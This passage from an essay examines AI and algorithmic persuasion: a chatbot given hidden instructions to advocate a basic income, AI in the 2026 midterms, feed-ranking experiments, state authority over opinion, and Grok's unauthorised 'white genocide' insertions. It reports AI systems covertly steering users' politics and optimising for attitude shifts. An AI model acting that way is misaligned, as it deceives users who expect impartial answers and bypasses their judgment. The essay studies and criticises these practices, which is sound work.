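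The hidden version had a weak effect partly because it seldom had a chance to make its case. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and never to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Yet people whose habits gave it more opportunities heard its case more than twice as often as others and were no more persuaded. People who used the hidden version also rated it as slightly more biased than others rated the ordinary chatbot, and they were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

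Here the more manipulative method had the smaller effect. People who wanted help with their budgets got political advocacy they had not asked for, from an assistant they had come to know, and its makers intended them not to notice. The other group could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could argue back, yet their attitudes moved ten times as far. The size of a change in attitude is therefore a poor guide to whether manipulation caused it. A rule that banned only large shifts would have forbidden the open argument while permitting the secret instructions.

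This does not show that concealment weakens persuasion, because the hidden chatbot also said much less about a basic income, with a median of 54 words in the conversations where it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot told either to slant its answers in favour of social media or to give a balanced view. The slant shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, so hidden bias may be considerably more effective when people raise the subject themselves. The moral point holds whatever the reason for the hidden campaign's weak effect, because it requires only that a method can be more manipulative and less effective than another, as this one was.

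Having only a weak effect doesn't excuse a hidden campaign, just as it doesn't excuse a misleading government letter. If a company ran a hidden campaign on its users, the people it persuaded would never have had the chance to hear the other side respond. An open conversation can also be manipulative, because telling someone that you are trying to persuade her does not make up for telling her things that are false.

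### Why elections have not changed as much as the experiments suggest

There is no good evidence that AI is deciding elections, even if a chatbot can move people 10 points in a quarter of an hour. The usual explanation is that experimenters pay people to have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the price of running a chatbot would suggest, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

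Evidence from the midterm elections of November 2026 supports his argument. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots to learn about the elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes two collections of real conversations in which between 5% and 18% of queries were political, and far more of these asked for facts than for opinions. Velez and colleagues report lower figures for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About 0.5% of American conversations with it in late September concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

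By a rough calculation, the national vote would shift by about 1.7 points if everyone in Pew's 8% had one openly persuasive conversation, all the conversations favoured the same side, and each was as effective as the one about a basic income. That could easily decide a close election, but all three assumptions are far too generous. Most people have firmer views about the main parties than about a basic income, and most of the 8% were looking for information, not an argument.

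Campaigns can also use AI to contact voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots in the midterms to exchange text messages with voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, asking people what they care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia whose campaign used one, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them. Whether that is manipulative depends a good deal on whether voters know that no person is listening, at least until a staff member reads a summary of the conversation.

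AI can also mislead voters when it isn't being used to persuade them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a fake video, linked to Russia, that accused the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. Anyone who asked those tools about the candidate would have taken the answer as neutral information, without the skepticism they would apply to an opponent's advertisement.

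It is too early to say that AI had no effect on the midterms. A month after the vote, no study seems to have measured whether it changed any result, and small effects are hard to find in election returns. AI may also have changed thousands of people's minds without changing who won, if both candidates' chatbots persuaded equally well and their effects cancelled out.

That kind of balance makes one-sided campaigning tolerable, and it may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the best systems could go to whoever has the most money. They add that equal access would not solve the problem, because the companies that build these systems can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a leading model argued for one candidate's tax plan but not the other's, voters would still see two campaigns, but only one could use that model to persuade them.

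## May a recommender system shape its users' attitudes?

Unlike a campaign, which has to say something to persuade a voter, a social media company can change what she thinks by reordering what other people have said. Every post in her feed may be sincere, and the company may have no opinion about any of them, but she will read only the first few dozen. Usually nobody chooses the order for its effect on her attitudes. Some researchers think someone should, because a different order might make people less hostile to their political opponents.

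### How engagement ranking works

When the voter opens the app, a recommender system collects posts it could show her, from accounts she follows and accounts she doesn't. It predicts how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways, combines these predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

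That score doesn't refer to her opinions, but they can still change. If she tends to stop at posts that insult the other party, she will see more of them, and she may come to think worse of its supporters. She may start following an activist the system happened to show her. People who write posts can also see which ones spread, so they have a reason to write similar ones. That changes what she reads even if she turns the ranking off.

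People can read every reply in a quarrel and later wish they hadn't, so their clicks may not support a company's claim that it only gives them what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this claim in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked each person about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

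The tweets the system picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more partisan hostility (by 0.24) than the newest tweets. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Overall, people liked the system's picks very slightly more than the newest tweets, but they liked its political picks less (by 0.18). Clicks therefore seem to be a poor guide to what people want to read about politics.

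The comparison tweets came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, so their taste in accounts can't explain the difference. But the researchers asked about each tweet immediately after showing it, and irritation at the other party may fade within hours.

### Do the effects last?

During the 2020 American election, Meta allowed academics to alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. Meta's staff took part in the research, but the company could not block the results. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and co-authors replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones (summarised in IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones. Their polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

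Another experiment tested the theory that people become more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of what the typical American user saw came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from sources on the other side. The researchers studied 23,377 users and cut the like-minded share by about a third for some of them. This had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured.

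These results make it hard to blame ranking for most of America's partisan hostility, but smaller effects are still possible. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out shifts of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They could easily have missed a shift of one degree on the feeling thermometer, which might matter across a whole country. Their participants also still lived among people whose feeds had not changed, and politicians and journalists still wrote posts for the old ranking.

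A later study suggests another reason why turning a ranking off may show no effect. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its ranked or its chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 who completed the study, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right, compared with those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

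Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible cause in the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed and far fewer posts from news organisations (11% compared with 27%). People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Anyone who later turned the ranking off would still follow those activists and see their posts. If this is right, an "off" switch is a limited remedy, because it doesn't restore the feed that users would have had without the ranking.

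The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users, for example in how much control they like to have, and the researchers could not measure every such difference. The change in views also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, so the study does not confirm that the brief hostility Milli and colleagues recorded builds up over time. It shows that a ranking can change opinions about particular issues without changing how people feel about the parties.

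### Does "manipulation" fit an unintended effect?

Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at X wanted its users to think less of Zelensky. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced the ranking in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. The bias therefore need not reflect Musk's wishes, and perhaps nobody intended it.

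On Klenk's account, a feed manipulates people into staying on the app if it is built to show whatever posts keep them there. Its effect on their view of Zelensky, however, is a by-product, more like pollution from a factory than like a lie. If the most engaging posts that summer had praised him, the same system would have moved opinion the other way.

A company that has good evidence of what its ranking does to people's opinions, and keeps the ranking because it is profitable, can't call the effect an accident and is at least reckless. Baron counts recklessness about one's methods as enough for manipulation, so on that view the company might also be manipulating its users' politics. Others will call it negligence. Either way, the company has much the same duties to measure the effect, tell users about it and offer them an alternative. The case for calling it manipulation would be much stronger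 if the system kept people angry because angry people click more, since the change in attitude would then serve the system's purpose.

Some of the influence is also the users' own doing. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. It would be odd to say that YouTube manipulated someone into watching a channel they had looked for and subscribed to.

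### Turning a survey measure into a ranking rule

The harder case is a feed designed to improve attitudes. Jia and colleagues began with a survey measure of eight anti-democratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence, distrust of people in general and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Because the survey measures people, they adapted it to posts by writing a coding scheme for rating how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For partisan dislike, a post scored 3 if it both called the other side names and used emotion or exaggeration, 2 if it did only one of these, and 1 if it did neither. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

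Two of the researchers rated 405 real Facebook posts by hand and gave the same rules to GPT-4. On a test set of 200 posts, GPT-4's totals produced much the same order as the researchers' totals, with a correlation of 0.75. The new feed sorted posts from the lowest total to the highest. Jia and colleagues call this method of turning a survey measure into a ranking rule a societal objective function.

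They first tested it on 1,380 Democrats and Republicans, using the hand ratings. Most participants spent about seven minutes with a mock feed of 60 political posts, while one group saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. The table compares each group's hostility towards the other party with that of people who read a feed ranked by engagement.

| What people read | Difference in hostility (degrees out of 100) |
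|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Equal attention to liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (could be chance) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

In a further experiment with 558 people, GPT-4 did the rating, and the reordered feed reduced hostility by 5.5 degrees, again about a quarter of a standard deviation. In both experiments, people spent about as long on the reordered feed as on the engagement feed.

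Sorting posts by date worked as well as sorting them by their effect on democracy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that engagement ranking may be the main danger. They recommend their own method partly because companies may want to keep control over what appears in a feed. That is a reason for a company to prefer the method, but it does little to justify adjusting users' feelings when sorting by date worked as well.

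People who read no feed had the lowest hostility. The redesigned feed therefore seems to have spared users some of the hostility that the engagement feed produced, but there is no sign that it made anyone friendlier than they would have been with no feed. That makes the redesign easier to defend, since a company needs less justification for reducing hostility that its own feed causes than for creating warmth towards a party that users would not otherwise feel.

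The new order had no effect on support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept the result of a lost election. This is a problem because the usual reason for worrying about partisan dislike is that it may weaken democracy. If people become five degrees warmer towards their opponents but remain just as willing to ignore an election result, the feed has improved the measured attitude without producing the expected benefit. Jia and colleagues reasonably reply that such views are harder to change in a short session, but a much longer experiment also found no clear evidence of that benefit.

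### Experiments on real feeds

Only a few per cent of what most people see on social media is political, so seven minutes of only political posts is unusually concentrated exposure. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's own X feeds as they loaded. A language model counted how many of the eight anti-democratic traits each political post showed, and the extension moved posts with four or more down the feed. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who saw at least some political posts. During the summer before the 2024 election, the researchers left each participant's feed unchanged for three days as a baseline, then altered some of the feeds for the next seven.

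People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group. In a parallel experiment, people who were shown more of them ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The effect ran in both directions, which is good evidence that the posts caused it. Those who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not check whether the added warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

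Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. For about six months around the same election, their extension altered what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The study had 9,386 participants and compared five changes, three of them chosen through a competition. The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes. The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

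Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. That is about a ninth of the effect in the mock feed, and far too small for Nyhan and colleagues to have ruled out. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as American polarisation has increased every two and a half years. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one small improvement could be luck. But the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size on the thermometer, which makes luck less likely.

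Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their extension could not run on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and because politicians might write more constructive posts if such posts spread further. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. The study found no significant change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for opponents, although participants became slightly more trusting of others in general.

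The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Someone who wants Americans to like their opponents more may dislike a measure that also improves when Americans like their own side less.

The effects on use were tiny and mixed. People spent about 20 seconds a day more on X, 20 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. An index of positive experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but made people's experience measurably worse. Promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042, with no significant harm to their experience. A company that looked only at polarisation would choose the added news, even though the difference between the two reductions could easily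 be chance and its users would enjoy the platform less.

### Scoring posts is different from scoring people

These systems rank posts by predefined traits, and users' survey answers never go back into the ranking, so none of them optimises a measured attitude the way the vaccine agent does. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned directly from how far people's opinions had moved.

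This difference limits what the software can do. A feed that demotes name-calling does so whether or not it makes a particular user warmer to her opponents. If her thermometer rating were the objective, the software could try anything that raised it, such as hiding true reports of the other party's corruption or showing her unchecked stories that flatter that party. Critics can also read a written coding scheme and argue with it, which is much harder to do with a pattern that software has found in millions of survey answers.

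The step from one design to the other is fairly small. Piccardi and colleagues put short surveys into people's feeds, and Stray and colleagues inserted a question every week. Both groups used the answers for research, but a company could use them to train its ranking system. Anyone who approves of a societal objective function should therefore ask for a commitment not to train on users' survey answers.

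Ranking by content can still mislead people. Even if every post is genuine, a user who sees many politicians breaking with their party could conclude that the parties agree far more than they do. Engagement ranking may give her the opposite false impression, that her opponents are all furious. A company could check for both errors by asking users factual questions, such as what share of the other party's voters hold a certain view, and comparing the answers with polls. It could not check users' thermometer ratings this way, because there is no correct level of warmth to compare them with.

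### Would anyone notice?

The participants in the field experiments agreed to install an extension and could leave at any time. A company that changed the ranking for all its users might not ask them, and they probably wouldn't notice. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% had noticed nothing, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. A feed like this fails Bovens's requirement that a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge, because users can't see which posts it has left out.

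Jia and colleagues asked people whether the mock platform had threatened free expression or tried to manipulate its users. The feed with blurred posts drew much stronger complaints than any other, while the feeds that demoted or replaced posts drew no more than usual. The researchers take this as a good sign for quiet reordering, but it could as easily be a warning. Users can see when a post has been blurred but not when one has been demoted, so the lack of complaints about demotion doesn't mean they agreed to it.

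The obvious remedy is for the company to say that it moves hostile political posts down the feed to reduce partisan hatred, publish the rules and let people switch the feature off. It is unclear whether the feed would still reduce hatred, because the researchers told participants as little as they could about what they were testing. Defaults usually keep working when people are told about them, so this one might too. If it didn't, that would suggest that the effect had depended on people not knowing, and a company should not want to rely on that.

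Piccardi and colleagues argue that their experiment added no extra risk because platforms already rearrange people's feeds. That is a weak defence of the half that deliberately made people colder towards their opponents. As with Jones on the subway, a deliberate push needs its own justification. Participants' consent and payment justify the experiment better, but a company that experimented on its users without telling them could not appeal to either.

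### Justified anger

A ranking that demotes hostile posts may also demote posts that people have good reason to write. If a party's leaders take bribes, furious posts about them are reasonable, and voters need to see those posts. Jia and colleagues accept that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice and say that a ranking should balance several values.

Under the researchers' rules for rating "support for undemocratic practices", a post that supports no such practice still gets 2 out of 3 if it contains either partisan name-calling or "emotion or exaggeration". An emotional post against election fraud could therefore score higher than an unemotional post on another subject. Real support for undemocratic practices was very rare in the posts, and GPT-4's ratings on this part of the measure agreed with the researchers' no better than chance. The total scores agreed well because most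 of the variation came from other parts, such as partisan dislike. A feed ranked this way would show users fewer heated political posts, which many of them might like, but it would be presented as protecting democracy.

Demoting a post can have nearly the same effect as deleting it. In their experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved a post down by its position multiplied by ten times its score. A post in third place with five of the eight traits therefore dropped about 150 places, which is more than the 94 posts a typical participant saw in a day.

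A better rule would distinguish attacks on what politicians have done from contempt for everyone who votes for them. "The minister lied about the hospital figures" might be angry and true, whereas "people who vote for that party are vermin" offers no reasons. Language models can probably make this distinction well enough to be useful, but a company would have to test them on posts from protest movements and minorities, whose way of speaking they may misread. The company should also let writers find out when it has demoted their posts and appeal the decision.

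### Does every ranking already embed values?

Defenders of redesigned feeds have a good general reply to these objections. A feed has to put posts in some order, and every order favours something. Engagement ranking favours whatever holds people's attention, and chronological order favours those who post often. A company affects democracy even if it refuses to consider how. Jia and colleagues argue that it is better to make the values built into a ranking explicit, so that people can see and adjust them.

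This reply refutes the idea that engagement ranking is neutral and that only its critics want to impose their values. A company that promotes the angriest posts because they keep people scrolling cannot credibly complain about social engineering. But the reply does not show that one set of values is as good as another, or that a company may promote any attitude it likes. A feed designed to make users warmer towards the governing party would also make its values explicit, but that alone would not justify it.

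The aims differ in how many people could reasonably reject them. Most Democrats and most Republicans can accept a rule against calling each other vermin. They are less likely to agree that it is wrong to oppose working with the other party, which is treated as a fault in the eight-part measure. Someone who thinks the other party is dismantling the courts may refuse to compromise because they want to protect democracy. Stray and colleagues try to answer this worry by saying they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. They also admit that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence or weakens democratic norms. While that remains uncertain, a company has a stronger case for demoting threats and insults, which are bad in themselves, than for pursuing warmth as a means to something else.

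### Letting users choose

If users chose the values themselves, much of the dispute over whose values to use would disappear. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system that already lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools for building and sharing custom feeds on the social network Bluesky. On most platforms, though, the controls mainly let users remove content, and the company ranks the rest.

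A choice protects people only if they can tell what they have chosen. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that, for most of the values it tested, people could on average recognise a feed ranked by a single value. The study then let people pick several values at once, because more settings give finer control but may make the result harder to judge. A woman who has set sliders for tradition, fairness and humour may be unable to tell whether her feed matches them.

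People may also choose feeds that flatter them. Milli and colleagues used their survey answers to construct a hypothetical feed of the tweets each person wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. With only 20 or so tweets per person to choose from, the researchers could not find out whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from opponents. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without leaning further towards the reader's own side. A platform could likewise follow its users' wishes first and use a social aim only to choose between posts they want equally.

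Asking for users' consent need not make an intervention much less effective. Stray and colleagues point to an experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, who invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics. Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, close to the 0.044 that Stray and colleagues achieved by inserting news into people's feeds. A conservative who subscribes to a liberal newspaper knows where the articles come from and can unsubscribe. An invitation is therefore preferable wherever enough people accept it.

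Most people will never touch the settings. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using X's ranked feed, the default. A company therefore can't meet its responsibility just by adding settings, because the default decides what most of its users read. The company should announce its default and be able to defend it to users of either party. Engagement ranking that shows people political posts they would rather not see does badly by that standard.

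A user's choice is also limited as a justification for a feed because the feed affects people who never chose it. A man may knowingly pick a feed full of contempt for his immigrant neighbours, and they will have to live with the result. That is a reason not to recommend such posts to people who have not asked for them, but a weaker reason to stop him from following the accounts that post them.

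## Who has the authority to choose the attitude a population should hold?

A voter can turn off a feed she dislikes, but she will still live under a government elected partly by people whose feeds influenced their votes. Even if nobody deceived or pressured those people, she could object that a company, or the government itself, had decided what the country was going to think, and ask who gave it the right.

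### What scale adds

A campaign that raises support for a proposal by one percentage point among ten million voters adds 100,000 supporters. If those people would otherwise have voted against it, the margin shifts by 200,000 votes. Yet nearly all of the ten million would notice no change in themselves and would be right to say that the campaign had not changed their minds.

Researchers may miss such a shift too. Velez and colleagues estimated that their hidden chatbot campaign had an effect of one percentage point on an imaginary referendum, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7. In a country of ten million voters, the upper end would equal 370,000 people. A large platform that compared two groups of a million users could measure a change in a yes-or-no answer to within about 0.14 points. The company could therefore know that it had moved public opinion when nobody else could tell.

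### A crisis of legitimacy

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) discusses the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. One way to criticise this, which Benn and Lazar call interactional, is to look for a wrong done to a particular person, such as an invasion of her privacy. They prefer a structural approach, looking at how all these interactions together distribute power, knowledge and resources.

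Benn and Lazar doubt that online advertising has much effect on most individuals, so they think talk of "remote control" is exaggerated. They worry more about "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour but the attempts together change a group's behaviour. Such manipulation gives a few people power over millions who never agreed to it. It also damages public debate even when it fails, because citizens have less reason to listen to their neighbours if they suspect that somebody else planted those neighbours' opinions. Benn and Lazar conclude that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

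Most theories of manipulation hold that it wrongs each person individually. A mother who vaccinated her child because of an exaggerated story has a complaint, no matter how many other parents heard the story. Benn and Lazar respond that the manipulator shows her less disrespect if the attempt was unlikely to work. Suppose a trick fools one person in a thousand. If that person's complaint were as serious as if the trick had been certain to work, and if a failed attempt were nearly as bad as a successful one, then the other 999 would also have serious complaints, which Benn and Lazar find implausible.

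The argument depends on the assumption that failed attempts are nearly as bad as successful ones. Someone who thinks results matter more can say that the one victim has a serious complaint and the other 999 have minor ones. Benn and Lazar also accept that low odds don't reduce the damage to the victim's autonomy. The structural critique therefore doesn't replace the mother's complaint.

Asking who has the authority to choose a population's attitude is most useful when nobody can complain of being manipulated. If a single company showed a whole country accurate, clearly labelled arguments for one side of a referendum, each message might count as rational persuasion, but the company would still have chosen which side to help.

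Benn and Lazar are less sure what to do about it. They think some central authority has to set common standards, but the companies have no legitimate claim to that role, and a government with the same access to people's lives would be even more dangerous. Even a well-meant correction can make matters worse, because a company that promotes more reliable news or a less hostile feed has to decide what is good for people to read, which adds to its power.

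### Can a government set the opinion it answers to?

In a democracy, public opinion is supposed to control the government. If ministers propose a pension reform and only 45% of voters support it, they have a reason to change it. Suppose they instead tell an AI agent to raise support to 55%, and then cite that figure as their mandate. The survey might accurately record what people now think, but it would be much weaker evidence that the government was doing what people wanted, because the government had shaped the opinion it was citing. Using only true messages would reduce this problem but not remove it, since ministers would still choose which truths to spread and could usually outspend their critics.

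Taken strictly, this argument would forbid ministers to defend any policy. Greene (2022), in *Government Counterspeech*, quotes the legal scholar Edward Ziegler, who wrote that democracies try to find out what the public thinks and act on it, while autocracies try to engineer public opinion. Greene replies that every democracy tries to engineer it too. He is right, and some of this is desirable, since a minister who never argued for a necessary but unpopular tax would be doing her job badly. The public can still control a government that tries to influence its opinions, as long as people can hear the government's critics and vote the government out.

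Greene therefore considers circumstances such as the government's purpose, whether it admits to being the source, whether people have other sources of information, and whether it attacks particular people or groups. He imagines officials responding to false claims about face masks in a pandemic. They could publish their own evidence, pay popular social media users to share it, or hire a firm whose bots insult anyone who repeats the claims. The first is plainly acceptable and the last plainly isn't. Greene is strictest about elections, and quotes the legal scholar Thomas Emerson: "It is not the function of government to get itself reelected." He concedes that judges may find so many considerations unmanageable, but thinks officials should be guided by them anyway.

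By this reasoning, a government may give an AI agent the goal of making sure people know how to claim their pensions. Building support for a reform that legislators are still debating is a much more doubtful goal. Building approval of the government itself is the worst, because voters need to form that attitude independently to hold the government to account.

### May a state argue for its own principles?

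The state could avoid the circularity by promoting only the principles that democratic control depends on. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, the political theorist Corey Brettschneider (2010) argues that the state has a duty to promote them. In his view, it must allow the Ku Klux Klan to express racist views, because free citizens must be able to reject even the idea of equality. But it should also explain publicly why those views are wrong, or people may mistake its protection for approval. He calls this "democratic persuasion".

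He sets two limits on it. The state may argue with people but may not threaten or punish them for their opinions. And it may challenge only beliefs hostile to free and equal citizenship. It can condemn racism, for example, but not opposition to affirmative action, because someone who believes in equal citizenship could reasonably hold that view. He says public health messages may be permissible too, but on other grounds.

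The second limit would rule out much of what the redesigned feeds are meant to achieve. A state could argue against partisan violence, but it could not try to make Democrats like Republicans or either party's voters favour compromise.

Neutralists want the state to stay out of disputes about how people should live. *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes their principle as an extension of religious tolerance, since a state that may not favour a church should not favour any other view of what makes life worthwhile. Brettschneider tries to avoid the neutralist objection by limiting state persuasion to political equality. But Alexander, in *Brettschneider and democratic persuasion*, suspects that Brettschneider would not accept a government campaign that urged people to support classical liberal candidates and subsidised only classical liberal groups.

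Brettschneider can consistently refuse, because classical liberals and those who want more redistribution both offer plausible interpretations of equality. But somebody has to decide which interpretations are plausible, and any government will be tempted to exclude its opponents'. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a more active state, arguing that promoting good ways of life coerces people only indirectly, through their taxes. That may satisfy a taxpayer who resents the cost, but not a citizen who objects to the state trying to change her mind.

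Others accept Brettschneider's aim but worry about the methods. Fox (2016), in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion*, notes that Brettschneider's later book would allow the state to use emotional appeals and rhetoric if they are truthful and accompanied by reasons. Fox thinks this exceeds the state's authority. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that people should obey an authority when doing so helps them act on reasons they already have. On this view, the state can be justified in telling people what to do about a problem such as climate change, but not what to value.

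Fox disputes the idea that the state is only giving expert advice, which people are free to ignore. He argues that a financial adviser doesn't play the national anthem to win over a reluctant client. He would allow emotional methods only to draw attention to something people might otherwise overlook. A film about the Magdalene laundries, where Irish women were confined and forced to work, could use music to bring out the horror of particular events, but not simply to make viewers feel what the director wanted. Fox admits that the distinction is fine, because it depends on the director's intention.

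A numerical target falls on the wrong side of that line, because the target is itself a conclusion. An agent told to raise agreement with equal rights to 95% would keep the music wherever it raised agreement, whether or not it helped anyone see something new. Fox cites the philosopher George Tsai, who argues that even offering someone reasons can be disrespectful if it leaves her no chance to consider them for herself. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in one conversation may leave people no such chance.

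### Where could the authority come from?

Winning an election gives a government authority to make laws, including unpopular ones, but not to choose the opinions by which voters will judge it next time. Regulators' professional knowledge lets them tell parents how often a vaccine causes harm, but it doesn't equip them to decide how warmly Democrats should feel towards Republicans.

Consent is a better basis, at least for the person who gives it. A man who asks a chatbot to challenge his prejudices has chosen the target attitude himself. But his consent can't authorise anyone to influence his neighbour, though it may make doing so easier. Benn and Lazar point out that data from as few as one in five people can be enough to train a system that makes predictions about everyone else, so people gain little by refusing to share theirs. Persuasion can work the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues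 trained their reward model on conversations with volunteers, and a company could use such a model on people who hadn't volunteered.

Owning a platform gives a company some right to decide what appears on it, much as a newspaper's owner may use an editorial to tell readers how to vote. Readers know that an editorial is an opinion, and they can buy another paper. A chatbot's owner has a much weaker claim to insert a political opinion into an answer that users believe is impartial.

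An example of steering without any of these sources of authority came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation. If so, neither voters nor even the chatbot's owner had approved the message. Experts on South Africa reject the claim, and the users had asked about something else.

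If Musk had ordered the change himself, he could have cited his ownership, but he would have had no justification for raising the subject in an answer about sinuses. One edit to the instructions could also affect conversations with users all over the world. People noticed this one because the steering was so clumsy. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. This would work less well if the chatbot had been biased from the start.

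### When the state sets the target openly

The Chinese government openly uses regulation to promote the values it favours. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". Companies must prominently display content that fits those values, including on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, similarly require companies to uphold "core socialist values".

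The 2022 regulations also give users some protection. Companies must let people switch off personalised recommendations, and may not rig rankings or search results to influence public opinion for their own purposes. They are still required to steer opinion for the state.

A defender could say that engagement ranking already promotes values nobody voted for, and that a government is at least responsible for the whole country. Publishing the rules also makes the aim easier to discover than a secret change to a chatbot's instructions, though it gives citizens no power to refuse. The circularity objection still applies in full, because the Communist Party decides which values count as mainstream and people can't vote it out if they disagree. Once platforms have promoted those values for years, their popularity is poor evidence that people would have chosen them freely.

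### Should anyone try to raise public trust in AI?

Governments want people to use helpful technology and companies want customers, so both have reason to increase public trust in AI. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that more trust is not a sensible aim in itself. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. The first question is whether someone is trustworthy, and the proper aim is for people to trust those who are and refuse to trust those who aren't.

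A single trust score doesn't show how well people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose people see equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from a medical chatbot. At first they accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones, or 55% overall. After a campaign, they accept 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones, or 85% overall. An agent rewarded for raising trust would have earned a high reward, but the gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people distinguish the answers, has shrunk from 30 points to 10.

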